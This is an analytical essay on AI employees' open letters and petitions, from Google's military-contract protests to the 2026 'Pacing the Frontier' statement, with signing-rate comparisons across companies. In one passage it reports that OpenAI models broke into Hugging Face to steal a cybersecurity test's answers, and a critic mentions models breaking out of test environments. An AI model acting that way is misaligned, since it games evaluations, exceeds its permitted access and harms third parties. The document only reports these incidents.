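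On 27 April, Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports more than 600 signers from DeepMind, the cloud business and other divisions, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not monitor what the military did with its models. The signers argued that "trust us" would be the only safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

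Google announced a classified contract before the end of the month. On 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The contract allows any lawful government purpose. It also includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", as rendered in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report.

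Both large 2026 protests drew a much smaller share of Google's workforce than the Maven letter had. Lee gives Google's headcount as about 187,000 in mid-2025, so 800 signers are about 0.4 per cent and 600 are about 0.3 per cent, compared with almost 5 per cent in 2018. Opposition to military work may well have faded, particularly as new staff joined a company that no longer promised to avoid weapons. But the circumstances of the letters also differed, and any of the differences could have reduced the share of supporters who heard of a letter and were willing to sign it. The Maven letter circulated for weeks inside Google and concerned work that the company was already doing. The February 2026 letter opposed something that Google had not yet agreed to, and signers had to find a public website and prove where they worked. The April letter came only days before the contract, so it had little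 time to spread.

### Moral refusal, misuse and loss of control

The table lists the main demands in these letters and, using the earlier test, whether a signer would be reassured to learn that the system worked perfectly. The middle column gives the most likely concerns, but individual signers will have had others.

| Demand | Likely concern | Would perfectly reliable AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
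| Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology (2018) | Moral responsibility for killing | No |
| Refuse domestic mass surveillance (February 2026) | Abuse of power by a government | No |
| Refuse killing without human oversight (February 2026) | Dignity and accountability, or errors by the system | For some signers |
| Refuse classified work (April 2026) | Errors, concentration of power, no way to monitor use | Only the worry about errors |

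The signers of the April letter raised both concerns in one sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026): "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." Better engineering would reduce the mistakes, but it would probably centralise power further, because a government can do more with a surveillance system that rarely fails.

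The worry about mistakes comes closest to loss-of-control risk but differs from it. A model that confuses an ambulance with a missile launcher is unreliable, and a person can fix that by testing it more or keeping it away from targeting. People who fear losing control worry about systems that pursue their own aims and resist correction. Signers with very different views of AI can both have good reasons to sign. One might think present models are far too clumsy for war and, for that reason, find it hard to imagine them escaping anyone's control. Another might think models are becoming so capable that giving them weapons is the worst possible preparation for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

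People who later resigned over military work show more clearly how these beliefs combine. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. Her doubts began when she learned of Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She resigned in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. In her farewell letter she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in society as it is now would "definitely be a net evil".

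Yet Liguori's name and job title are on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers agreed that there is a real risk of AI advancing beyond people's ability to control it. Someone who saw only the July list might think she worried mainly about loss of control, while someone who saw only the news of her resignation might think she did not worry about it at all. Both acts make sense if she thinks that the technology is moving too fast and that her employer was selling it to the wrong people.

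Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google, is on the same list and left DeepMind earlier that month. According to 王, he told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate both for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings and for later developing superintelligence safely. He thought this weak oversight made both dangers worse.

Others had narrower reasons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. Fortune quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". A person could say that without rejecting every military contract or fearing superintelligence. Turner worked on AI safety, but *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives his reasons as broken ethical promises and contract restrictions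 that he considered even weaker than OpenAI's.

These four people were unusually committed and willing to explain themselves, so we cannot infer from them how often ordinary signers have both worries. Matching the names on *We Will Not Be Divided* with those on *Pacing the Frontier* would help, but it would miss much of the overlap. About half of the February signers were named when Engadget looked, as were about three-quarters of the first-day signers in July. If people chose anonymity independently each time, matching would find only about 38 per cent of those who signed both. People who go public once are probably more willing to do so again, which would raise the figure, though not above half. A count of matching names is therefore a minimum.

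### What researchers said they would do

A survey conducted between the Maven protest and the recent letters allows a comparison of what researchers said they would do about weapons with what Google's staff did. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

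Of the researchers surveyed, 58 per cent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed colleagues working on military logistics software. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly in the media or online.

The survey also suggests that opposition to weapons did not simply follow from worry about AI in general. Respondents doing research in the United States rated their trust in the US military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. But the researchers surveyed attached significantly less importance than the public did to "value alignment", which the questionnaire defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. They were slightly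 more concerned than the public about failures of critical AI systems, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. These group figures cannot show whether the individuals who most opposed weapons were also the least worried about alignment, but they do show that a profession can be much more hostile to military work than the public is without being much more anxious about AI in general.

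The response to Maven looks timid compared with those answers. Almost 5 per cent of Google's workforce signed a letter, and the dozen or so who resigned amounted to 0.3 per cent of the number of signers. Part of the gap comes from the survey question, which combined resigning with threatening to resign. An employee gives up much less by threatening to resign, and can make the threat to a manager without leaving any public trace. The Google employees were also protesting a different kind of work. Greene had promised that Maven would not launch weapons, and many people who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon might accept software that sorts video for analysts.

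The respondents may also have been unrepresentative. Someone with strong feelings about military AI has more reason to spend 17 minutes, the median time, on a questionnaire about AI governance. If none of the researchers who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, the 31 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent of everyone contacted. That is close to the proportion of Google staff who signed the Maven letter, but only by coincidence, since the populations and actions are very different.

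The Maven protesters also won within about two months, so most of those who might eventually have quit no longer had a reason to. Google's April 2026 contract is a better test because the protest against it failed. More than 600 people had asked Pichai to refuse it. By late October, at least four people at Google had publicly tied their departures to its military work: Turner, Kirsch, Liguori and a director whose resignation Collins (2026) reported in June in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. The BBC found others who had left or were leaving, and some will have left without giving a reason. Even if the total were several times higher than four, it would be a small fraction of the signers, far below 31 per cent.

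Counting resignations soon after a decision makes the gap look wider than it is. Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday, but she did not resign until October. She would not have appeared in a count of resignations for nearly six months.

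## How a letter's wording decides who can sign it

Employees who sign a letter adopt words that someone else chose, whereas those who resign can explain the decision in their own words. The letter's drafters have to find wording that many people will accept. The more a letter claims or demands, the more each signature reveals about the signer, but the fewer people will sign.

In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent, 300 put it at 10 per cent, 400 at 2 per cent and 200 at zero. If one in ten of the people who agree with a letter signs it, changing the wording alone can greatly change the number of signatures.

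| Claim in the letter | Employees who agree | Signatures | Average estimate among those who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is some risk of catastrophe | 800 | 80 | About 10 per cent |
| The risk is at least 10 per cent | 400 | 40 | 17.5 per cent |
| The risk is at least 30 per cent | 100 | 10 | 40 per cent |

The mildest wording attracts eight times as many signatures as the strongest, but an outsider can infer from it only that each signer puts the risk above zero. Mowshowitz argued that *Pacing the Frontier* was on the "Pareto frontier" of this trade-off, meaning that it could not have made a stronger claim without losing signers.

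Wording also affects whether people are willing to sign. An employee who agrees with every line of a letter may still refuse to sign it because it accuses their employer of recklessness. Three public statements about AI's dangers, two from 2023 and one from 2026, handled these problems differently.

### The call for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). By 5 May there were 27,565 signatures.

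Anyone who accepted the whole text had to believe that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They also had to agree that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, and that the time to stop was now. The letter also proposed a long list of policies, including new regulators, watermarks for AI-generated content and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Disagreement with any of these was a reason not to sign.

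The letter was much less specific about the danger. Loss of control appears in it only as a question, next to questions about propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might replace people. Someone who thought AI would never escape human control could sign it out of concern about propaganda.

The letter's wording gave staff at AI developers good reason to hesitate, because signing meant publicly asking their own employer to stop its most important work. The institute's list of prominent signers includes three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the three, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the institute. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how many other employees signed.

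The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote its open letter after consulting a few experts and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw the text when asked to sign, and the institute acknowledged that some signers did not fully agree with it. It also reported that people maliciously added false names after the letter leaked on social media.

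### What the pause signers believed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the study for a course. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. The 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. Struckman and Kupiec spoke to 21 people, and others filled in forms that asked, for example, how strongly they agreed that a moratorium was necessary or would happen. The participants read and approved how the paper represented them.

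Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and several doubted that it was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Of the two computer scientists Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Moshe Vardi, Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

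They signed mainly for the effect they hoped the letter would have. Some wanted to help developers who felt trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted regulators to act, or the public to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders treated AI as too important to leave to the free market.

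Their worries were just as mixed, and included misinformation, fraud, unemployment, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. But Vardi wanted to deal with present dangers and thought that "doomsday is not upon us". Everyone agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market alone should not govern it.

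The sample was small, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". They had no comparison group of people who declined to sign. Most of the participants they quote were academics, whose careers did not depend on the companies they were criticising. Some may also have distanced themselves from the letter after weeks of public argument about it. The study is therefore a poor guide to how common each view was among the signers, but it is good evidence that such views existed, since Vardi signed the letter while rejecting most of it.

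Signers like Vardi count towards *f* in the earlier formula, the share of people who disagree with a text and sign it anyway. Nobody pressured him, as far as the study shows. He signed because he thought the letter would do some good. The economist David Henderson follows the opposite rule and turns down petitions he partly disagrees with. An analyst who doesn't know which rule a signer follows can tell from the text only what that person was willing to be associated with, which may be quite different from what they believe.

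### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

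Unlike the pause letter, this text required signers to believe that AI could cause human extinction and that the chance was high enough to deserve attention worldwide. But they did not have to want anyone to slow down, and they could oppose every existing proposal for regulation. They did not even have to worry about losing control of AI, since a terrorist who used AI to engineer a pandemic could also cause extinction.

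The statement proposed no policy, which made it acceptable to people who were building the technology. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leaders from Meta did. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which made false names much less likely than in the pause letter.

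In a later newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its extinction statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risks, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. A signature on the extinction statement is therefore better evidence that a person takes extinction seriously, while a signature on the pause letter is better evidence that they want AI development to slow down. Koppel and the chief executives could all agree that extinction was possible, even though he opposed building more powerful systems and they kept building them.

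### Asking for the tools to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* left out the pause letter's demand for an immediate stop and the extinction statement's claim about extinction. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

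The breach probably made some employees more willing to sign the 2026 statement, but the statement's main idea was older. Nolan reports that in June Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace an acceleration in AI development. The statement makes the same point in very similar words.

It has only a few sentences, and most of them ask little of the signer:

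- It begins by calling a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed". Almost nobody who works in AI would dispute either half.
- It reports that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A signer has to accept only that the companies believe this.
- The "real risk" of losing control is the only claim about danger that a signer has to share. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction.
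- It suggests that society "may need the option to buy time". The need is uncertain and the remedy is only an option, so a signer can think that a slowdown will probably never be necessary.
- It blames "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries for the lack of restraint, and does not accuse any company of recklessness.
- It addresses its request for pacing tools to the US government, so an employee who signs is asking nothing of their own employer.

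The wording was mild enough for Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI to sign. The table shows the three texts side by side.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Support an international effort to develop pacing tools |
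| Addressed to | AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| A signer must believe | The labs are racing dangerously and should stop now | AI could cause extinction, and the chance is high enough to matter | AI progress could outrun human control, and tools to pace it are worth having |
| A signer may doubt | That AI could cause extinction | That anyone should slow down | That extinction is a serious possibility, or that a slowdown will ever be needed |

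ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, nevertheless presented the statement as a plea to the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and they did not want a pause. That was true of many signers, but others published comments showing that they wanted to slow down soon.

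### What 70 signers wrote

On the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added a public comment in a personal capacity. The table groups all 70 by the main reason they gave. Many gave two or three reasons, so another reader might reasonably put about a dozen in a different row.

| Main reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments or international cooperation should steer AI | 17 | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic) wants binding regulation now |
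| AI is moving faster than safety work or society can | 15 | Ethan Perez (Anthropic) describes safety teams sprinting to prevent new risks every few months |
| The tools should exist in case people need them | 14 | Danny Sawyer (Google) prefers a researched plan to a sudden reaction in a crisis |
| Competition stops any company or country from slowing alone | 12 | Leo Gao (OpenAI) thinks people must slow the race to survive |
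| The danger itself is grave | 5 | Elizabeth Edwards-Appell (Anthropic) calls building uncontrolled superhuman AI "insane and suicidal" |
| Showing that many people agree makes coordination easier | 3 | John Schulman (Thinking Machines) wants common knowledge of the possible need to coordinate |
| No specific reason | 4 | Ali Egal (Anthropic) writes only "Think of all we love" |

The commenters disagreed widely about the size of the danger. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared resisting it to playing chess against an opponent who always wins. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but that the chance of catastrophe was worth taking seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet consider the current pace dangerous. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had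 exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking skills, and worried instead that criminals would use ordinary models to attack hospitals and schools.

They disagreed just as much about whether to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first stage of building a model) at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Sawyer expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped that they would not be "expansive or excessive". At least eight of the 70 expressed reservations about the effects of pacing, the risk of giving governments or a few companies too much power, or the meaning of the text.

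They also disagreed about China. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, thought an arms race with China was a much larger threat than competition between American labs. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he thought had shown interest in cooperating on safety.

Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, explained why common knowledge might matter. He wrote that coordination "becomes possible" once people in China, the United States and the various labs can all see that the others also want to slow down. Someone who signs for this reason is trying to change what other people expect, and could be either mildly concerned or terrified.

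The comments also contain first-hand observations. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, said that he had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, said the models were taking over more of his team's work every month. These observations deserve more weight than the forecasts in the comments because they describe what people have already seen. Surprisingly, only one commenter, Walker Smith of Meta, explicitly mentioned the Hugging Face breach, though alarm at it may have persuaded many others to sign.

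About half a dozen comments refer to human extinction or survival, but that doesn't mean few signers worry about it, since commenters wrote under an employer's name, usually with their own, and many wanted to persuade politicians. Drake Thomas of Anthropic was blunter elsewhere. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes him endorsing the statement as written while putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 per cent. An anonymous Google employee commented on the statement's website that people should spend their time understanding AI "even if the risk is very low". Both signed the statement despite their very different views of the danger.

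The signers who commented were not a random sample. Meta staff made up about 5 per cent of the first-day signers but wrote 20 per cent of the comments. Anonymous signers were nearly a quarter of the total but wrote only five comments. Frightened people and people with reservations both have a strong reason to comment, the latter because they may want to limit what their signature seems to endorse. Signers with moderate views may have felt the text already covered their views. If so, the comments exaggerate the disagreement among signers, though they still show that people with very different beliefs signed the same text.

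### The dispute over the softened text

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, had signed the 2023 pause letter. He reviewed the 2026 statement clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced and answered. Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger.

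Soares objected most to the opening sentence. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because he thought it presented AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care.

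For anyone counting signatures, his most important complaint was about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take it to mean today's problem of models breaking out of test environments, while signers would think of machines that improve and copy themselves until they replace humanity. He thought "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against such machines. He would instead have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". But he welcomed the sentence about losing control and the request itself.

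Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was the weakest sentence and preferred Soares's version of the request, but he thought many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". He defended the word "pace", and he read the reference to existing monitoring work as an attempt to win over the White House, while Soares thought the companies were pretending to have the problem under control. Mowshowitz wrote that the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", so that people with different views could sign.

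This is a persuasive defence of the campaign. A government is more likely to listen to more than a thousand employees, including senior scientists at rival companies, than to a few dozen who agree on everything. But the broad wording also weakens the statement as evidence of what employees believe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that "such strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning. The consensus was real, but it covered only three claims: that there is a real risk of losing control, that competition makes restraint difficult, and that somebody should develop tools.

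The word "pace" meant different things to different signers. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he and most of the signers he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Gao wanted to slow the race. Grace Atwood of Anthropic explained that slowing down, to her, meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety research without doing less research overall. Lauren Deason of Meta asked for much more clarity about what "pace" meant.

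The mild wording also changes how to interpret a decision not to sign. Mowshowitz thought the statement should ideally be uncontroversial. If he is right, many of the roughly 96 per cent of staff who did not sign on the first day probably agreed with it too. Refusal to sign the pause letter is easier to interpret, because the letter made many claims that a reader could reject.

The organisers published only one version of the letter, so nobody knows how many fewer people would have signed if it had included the word "stop". They could have let signers tick a second, stronger statement. If 400 of the 1,324 people who signed by 2 August had ticked it, outsiders would know that at least 400 employees held the stronger view, and the main text would have stayed as broad. The risk was that few signers would tick it, and opponents could have quoted the low number against the organisers.

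Dario Amodei, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, all senior figures, signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2026 text. Their 2023 signatures show that each was then prepared to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which their 2026 signatures do not show. In 2026, Song, now a vice president at Meta, nevertheless described deliberate pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary.

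## Signing rates compared across companies

Of the six letters, *Pacing the Frontier* allows the best comparison between workforces. Staff of any frontier company could sign it, and the list gives each signer's employer and often a job title. It attracted many more signatures at some companies than at others, and wording cannot explain the difference because everyone signed the same text.

### The count by employer

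The copy of the list saved on 28 July 2026 has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked mostly at small firms, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. Microsoft and Amazon had at most a few signers between them, and xAI had none.

The total rose quickly and then levelled off. The statement's website showed 1,171 names the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gave more than 1,290 about two days after the launch, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. By October the number of signatories from OpenAI had grown to 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed.

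About 86 per cent of the people on the list on 2 August had signed by the end of the first day. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Bloomberg first reported the letter while it was still circulating, so many of these early signers probably signed before the public saw the text. The first-day list therefore partly reflects whom the organisers and their friends knew.

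Andrew Trask's figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, date from that evening.

| Company | Signers | Headcount on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Share of combined headcount | Share of combined signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 40% | 32% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 39% | 18% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |

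Press reports accurately described the signers as more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, but that description doesn't show how unevenly the signatures were spread. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' staff and supplied half of the signatures. Without Anthropic, the combined signing rate falls from 4.2 to 2.7 per cent.

### Who belongs in the pool

Trask counted signatures by searching the website's text for each company's name. This also picks up company names in comments and job titles, so it may count a few people twice. The rates from the saved list are almost the same, at 9.6 per cent for Anthropic, 3.2 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Google.

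The headcounts are a bigger problem because LinkedIn relies on what people write in their own profiles, so it includes some former employees and misses anyone without a profile. But the errors would have to be very large to change the ranking. OpenAI's 350 signers would be 9.8 per cent of its staff only if it had about 3,570 employees, a third of the LinkedIn figure. Google DeepMind would reach the same rate only if it had about 2,030, a fifth of its LinkedIn figure.

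Google's signing rate is the hardest to measure. Trask's headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, but nearly all the signers gave their employer simply as Google, and some, such as Toby Scales, a security chief at Google Cloud, worked elsewhere in the company. If a quarter of the 199 signers worked outside DeepMind, DeepMind's rate would be about 1.5 per cent. Across all of Google, which had roughly 187,000 employees in mid-2025, the rate is about 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's rate is therefore either five or about 90 times Google's, depending on which headcount is used.

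The DeepMind figure is a better guide to opinion among people who do similar work to Anthropic's staff. Most Google employees do not build AI models, and few are likely to have thought a statement from "employees of frontier AI companies" was meant for them. Some Google staff outside DeepMind did sign, however, so all Google employees are formally the right pool.

Trask gave no rate for Meta, which employs tens of thousands of people. Its 62 signers would be 0.6 per cent of a workforce of 10,000. Dividing 62 by the size of Meta's AI laboratory alone would give a rate that is far too high, because the signers included a network engineer, a content producer and a software engineer at Reality Labs, Meta's headset division.

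Trask's headcounts do not separate technical staff from sales, recruiting and support staff. If all the signers were technical, OpenAI would have a higher signing rate among technical staff than Anthropic only if the technical share of its workforce were less than about a third of Anthropic's. For instance, if three-quarters of Anthropic's employees are technical, no more than about a quarter of OpenAI's could be. Two companies that make such similar products are unlikely to differ that much.

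The gap between OpenAI and DeepMind is narrower, but counting only technical staff would probably widen it. Technical staff probably make up a larger share of DeepMind's workforce, because DeepMind can leave much of the selling to the rest of Google, whereas OpenAI has its own sales force. DeepMind would have the higher signing rate only if its technical share were less than 58 per cent of OpenAI's.

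The table applies several of these adjustments. The technical shares in the last row are invented for illustration.

| Pool and count | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trask's figures | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| First-day list, same headcounts | 9.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| A quarter of Google's signers work outside DeepMind | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Everyone at Google | 9.8% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
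| Technical staff only, if they are 75% of Anthropic, 50% of OpenAI and 75% of DeepMind | 13.1% | 6.7% | 2.6% |

The companies rank in the same order in every row. The size of the gaps is much less certain, and in the last row Anthropic's signing rate is about twice OpenAI's rather than about three times.

### What equal agreement would require

If nobody signs a statement they disagree with, the signing rate is the product of three shares: the share of staff the statement reached, the share of those people who agreed with it, and the share of those who agreed who were willing to sign. Anthropic's signing rate was 2.9 times OpenAI's. If the same share agreed at both companies, reach multiplied by willingness must have been 2.9 times as high at Anthropic.

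At the other extreme, if reach and willingness to sign were the same at both companies, the whole gap came from agreement. Agreement at Anthropic cannot have been above 100 per cent, so at OpenAI it would have been 34 per cent at most. That is hard to believe, because the statement asked for little and OpenAI officially endorsed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the petition's language. If more than 34 per cent of OpenAI's staff agreed with the text, supporters at Anthropic must have been easier to reach or more willing to sign.

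Suppose that 60 per cent of staff at each company agreed with the letter. If 85 per cent of Anthropic employees heard of it in time and 19 per cent of the supporters among them signed, while the figures at OpenAI were 50 per cent and 11 per cent, the results would match the actual signing rates. Neither the difference in awareness nor the difference in willingness to sign is extreme.

Some features of Anthropic fit this explanation. It has about half as many employees as OpenAI, which makes it easier for a letter to circulate. Its chief executive and four other co-founders signed on the first day. The company had also published the statement's main argument in June, so employees who signed were repeating their employer's public position.

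But reach cannot explain much of the gap after the launch. Once the press had covered the statement and both companies had endorsed it, almost every interested OpenAI employee must have known about it. Yet OpenAI's count rose only from 330 to 394, about 3.8 per cent of the July headcount. Late supporters may have felt that one more name would add nothing to an already famous list. If so, they knew about the statement but were less willing to sign than they would have been a week earlier.

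Agreement could therefore have been equal at the two companies, but only if OpenAI's supporters were much less willing to sign than Anthropic's, even though both managements had made signing safer. It seems more likely that agreement was higher at Anthropic, but by much less than a factor of three. If 90 per cent agreed at Anthropic and 60 per cent at OpenAI, reach times willingness would still have to be about twice as high at Anthropic to explain the signing rates.

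The same calculation gives the even stranger result that no more than 20 per cent of DeepMind's staff could have agreed with the statement, if reach and willingness to sign had been the same there as at Anthropic. Yet Stephanie Chan, one of the Google signers, wrote in her comment that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. The Next Web lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as having officially endorsed the letter, so Google's staff may have felt less sure of their position.

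Meta's leaders sent employees mixed signals. Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed on the same day that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A worried engineer could cite Zhao as a precedent, but Zuckerberg's complaint was an obvious reason to keep quiet.

### Senior scientists, safety staff and recruiters

Signing rates also vary widely within companies, which company-wide figures don't show. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names had signed. The first twenty names on the website support this view, as nearly all are prominent. Eight are from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, four from Google, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. Besides the chief scientists, they include OpenAI's chief research officer and DeepMind's chief strategy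 officer. By the time the total had passed 1,300, the signers also included DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, according to SmarterX, an AI news and analysis firm.

A list with many leaders on it may mean that the people who know most about AI are the most worried, but there are other explanations. Organisers have good reason to approach famous scientists first, because famous names attract press coverage and make it easier for junior colleagues to sign. Senior staff also have less to fear from their employers. Either factor would put many leaders on the list even if worry were spread evenly through the company.

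A leader's absence also reveals little. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among those twenty, although both had spoken in favour of being able to pace AI. Altman told reporters the day after the launch that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

At least 34 of the first-day signers have job titles that mention safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or preparedness (the industry's word for work on catastrophic risks). Of those, 18 are from OpenAI, eight from Meta, five from Google and three from Anthropic.

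Taken literally, these numbers would mean that Anthropic's signers included hardly any safety staff, which is plainly wrong. Jan Leike, one of the best-known alignment researchers, is listed with only the company's name. Many others at Anthropic and OpenAI call themselves "Member of Technical Staff", a title that covers almost any technical job. Nicholas Joseph, who runs pretraining at Anthropic, uses it, and so does Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. The titles cannot show what proportion of a company's safety researchers signed, or whether safety researchers signed more often than other engineers. Differences between the companies on this measure mostly reflect how much detail signers gave about their jobs.

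Titles can still show that someone from a particular group signed. At least six OpenAI signers have "pretraining" in their titles, and others work on robotics, hardware and the company's coding product, so the signers are not all safety researchers. People whose work makes the models more capable also agreed that progress might outrun human control, or at least signed a statement to that effect.

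At least fifteen signers from Anthropic and OpenAI work in sales, recruiting, law or operations, including two account executives at Anthropic and an associate general counsel at OpenAI. Their signatures may reflect less inside information, but they are as good evidence of opinion within the company as scientists' signatures. A signing rate that excluded them would also have to exclude everyone else in those jobs from the headcount.

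A few signatories were not employees in the usual sense. Ben Buchanan signed as a consultant to Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. So few cases do not affect the rates, but they show that the organisers defined eligibility loosely.

### Nobody from xAI

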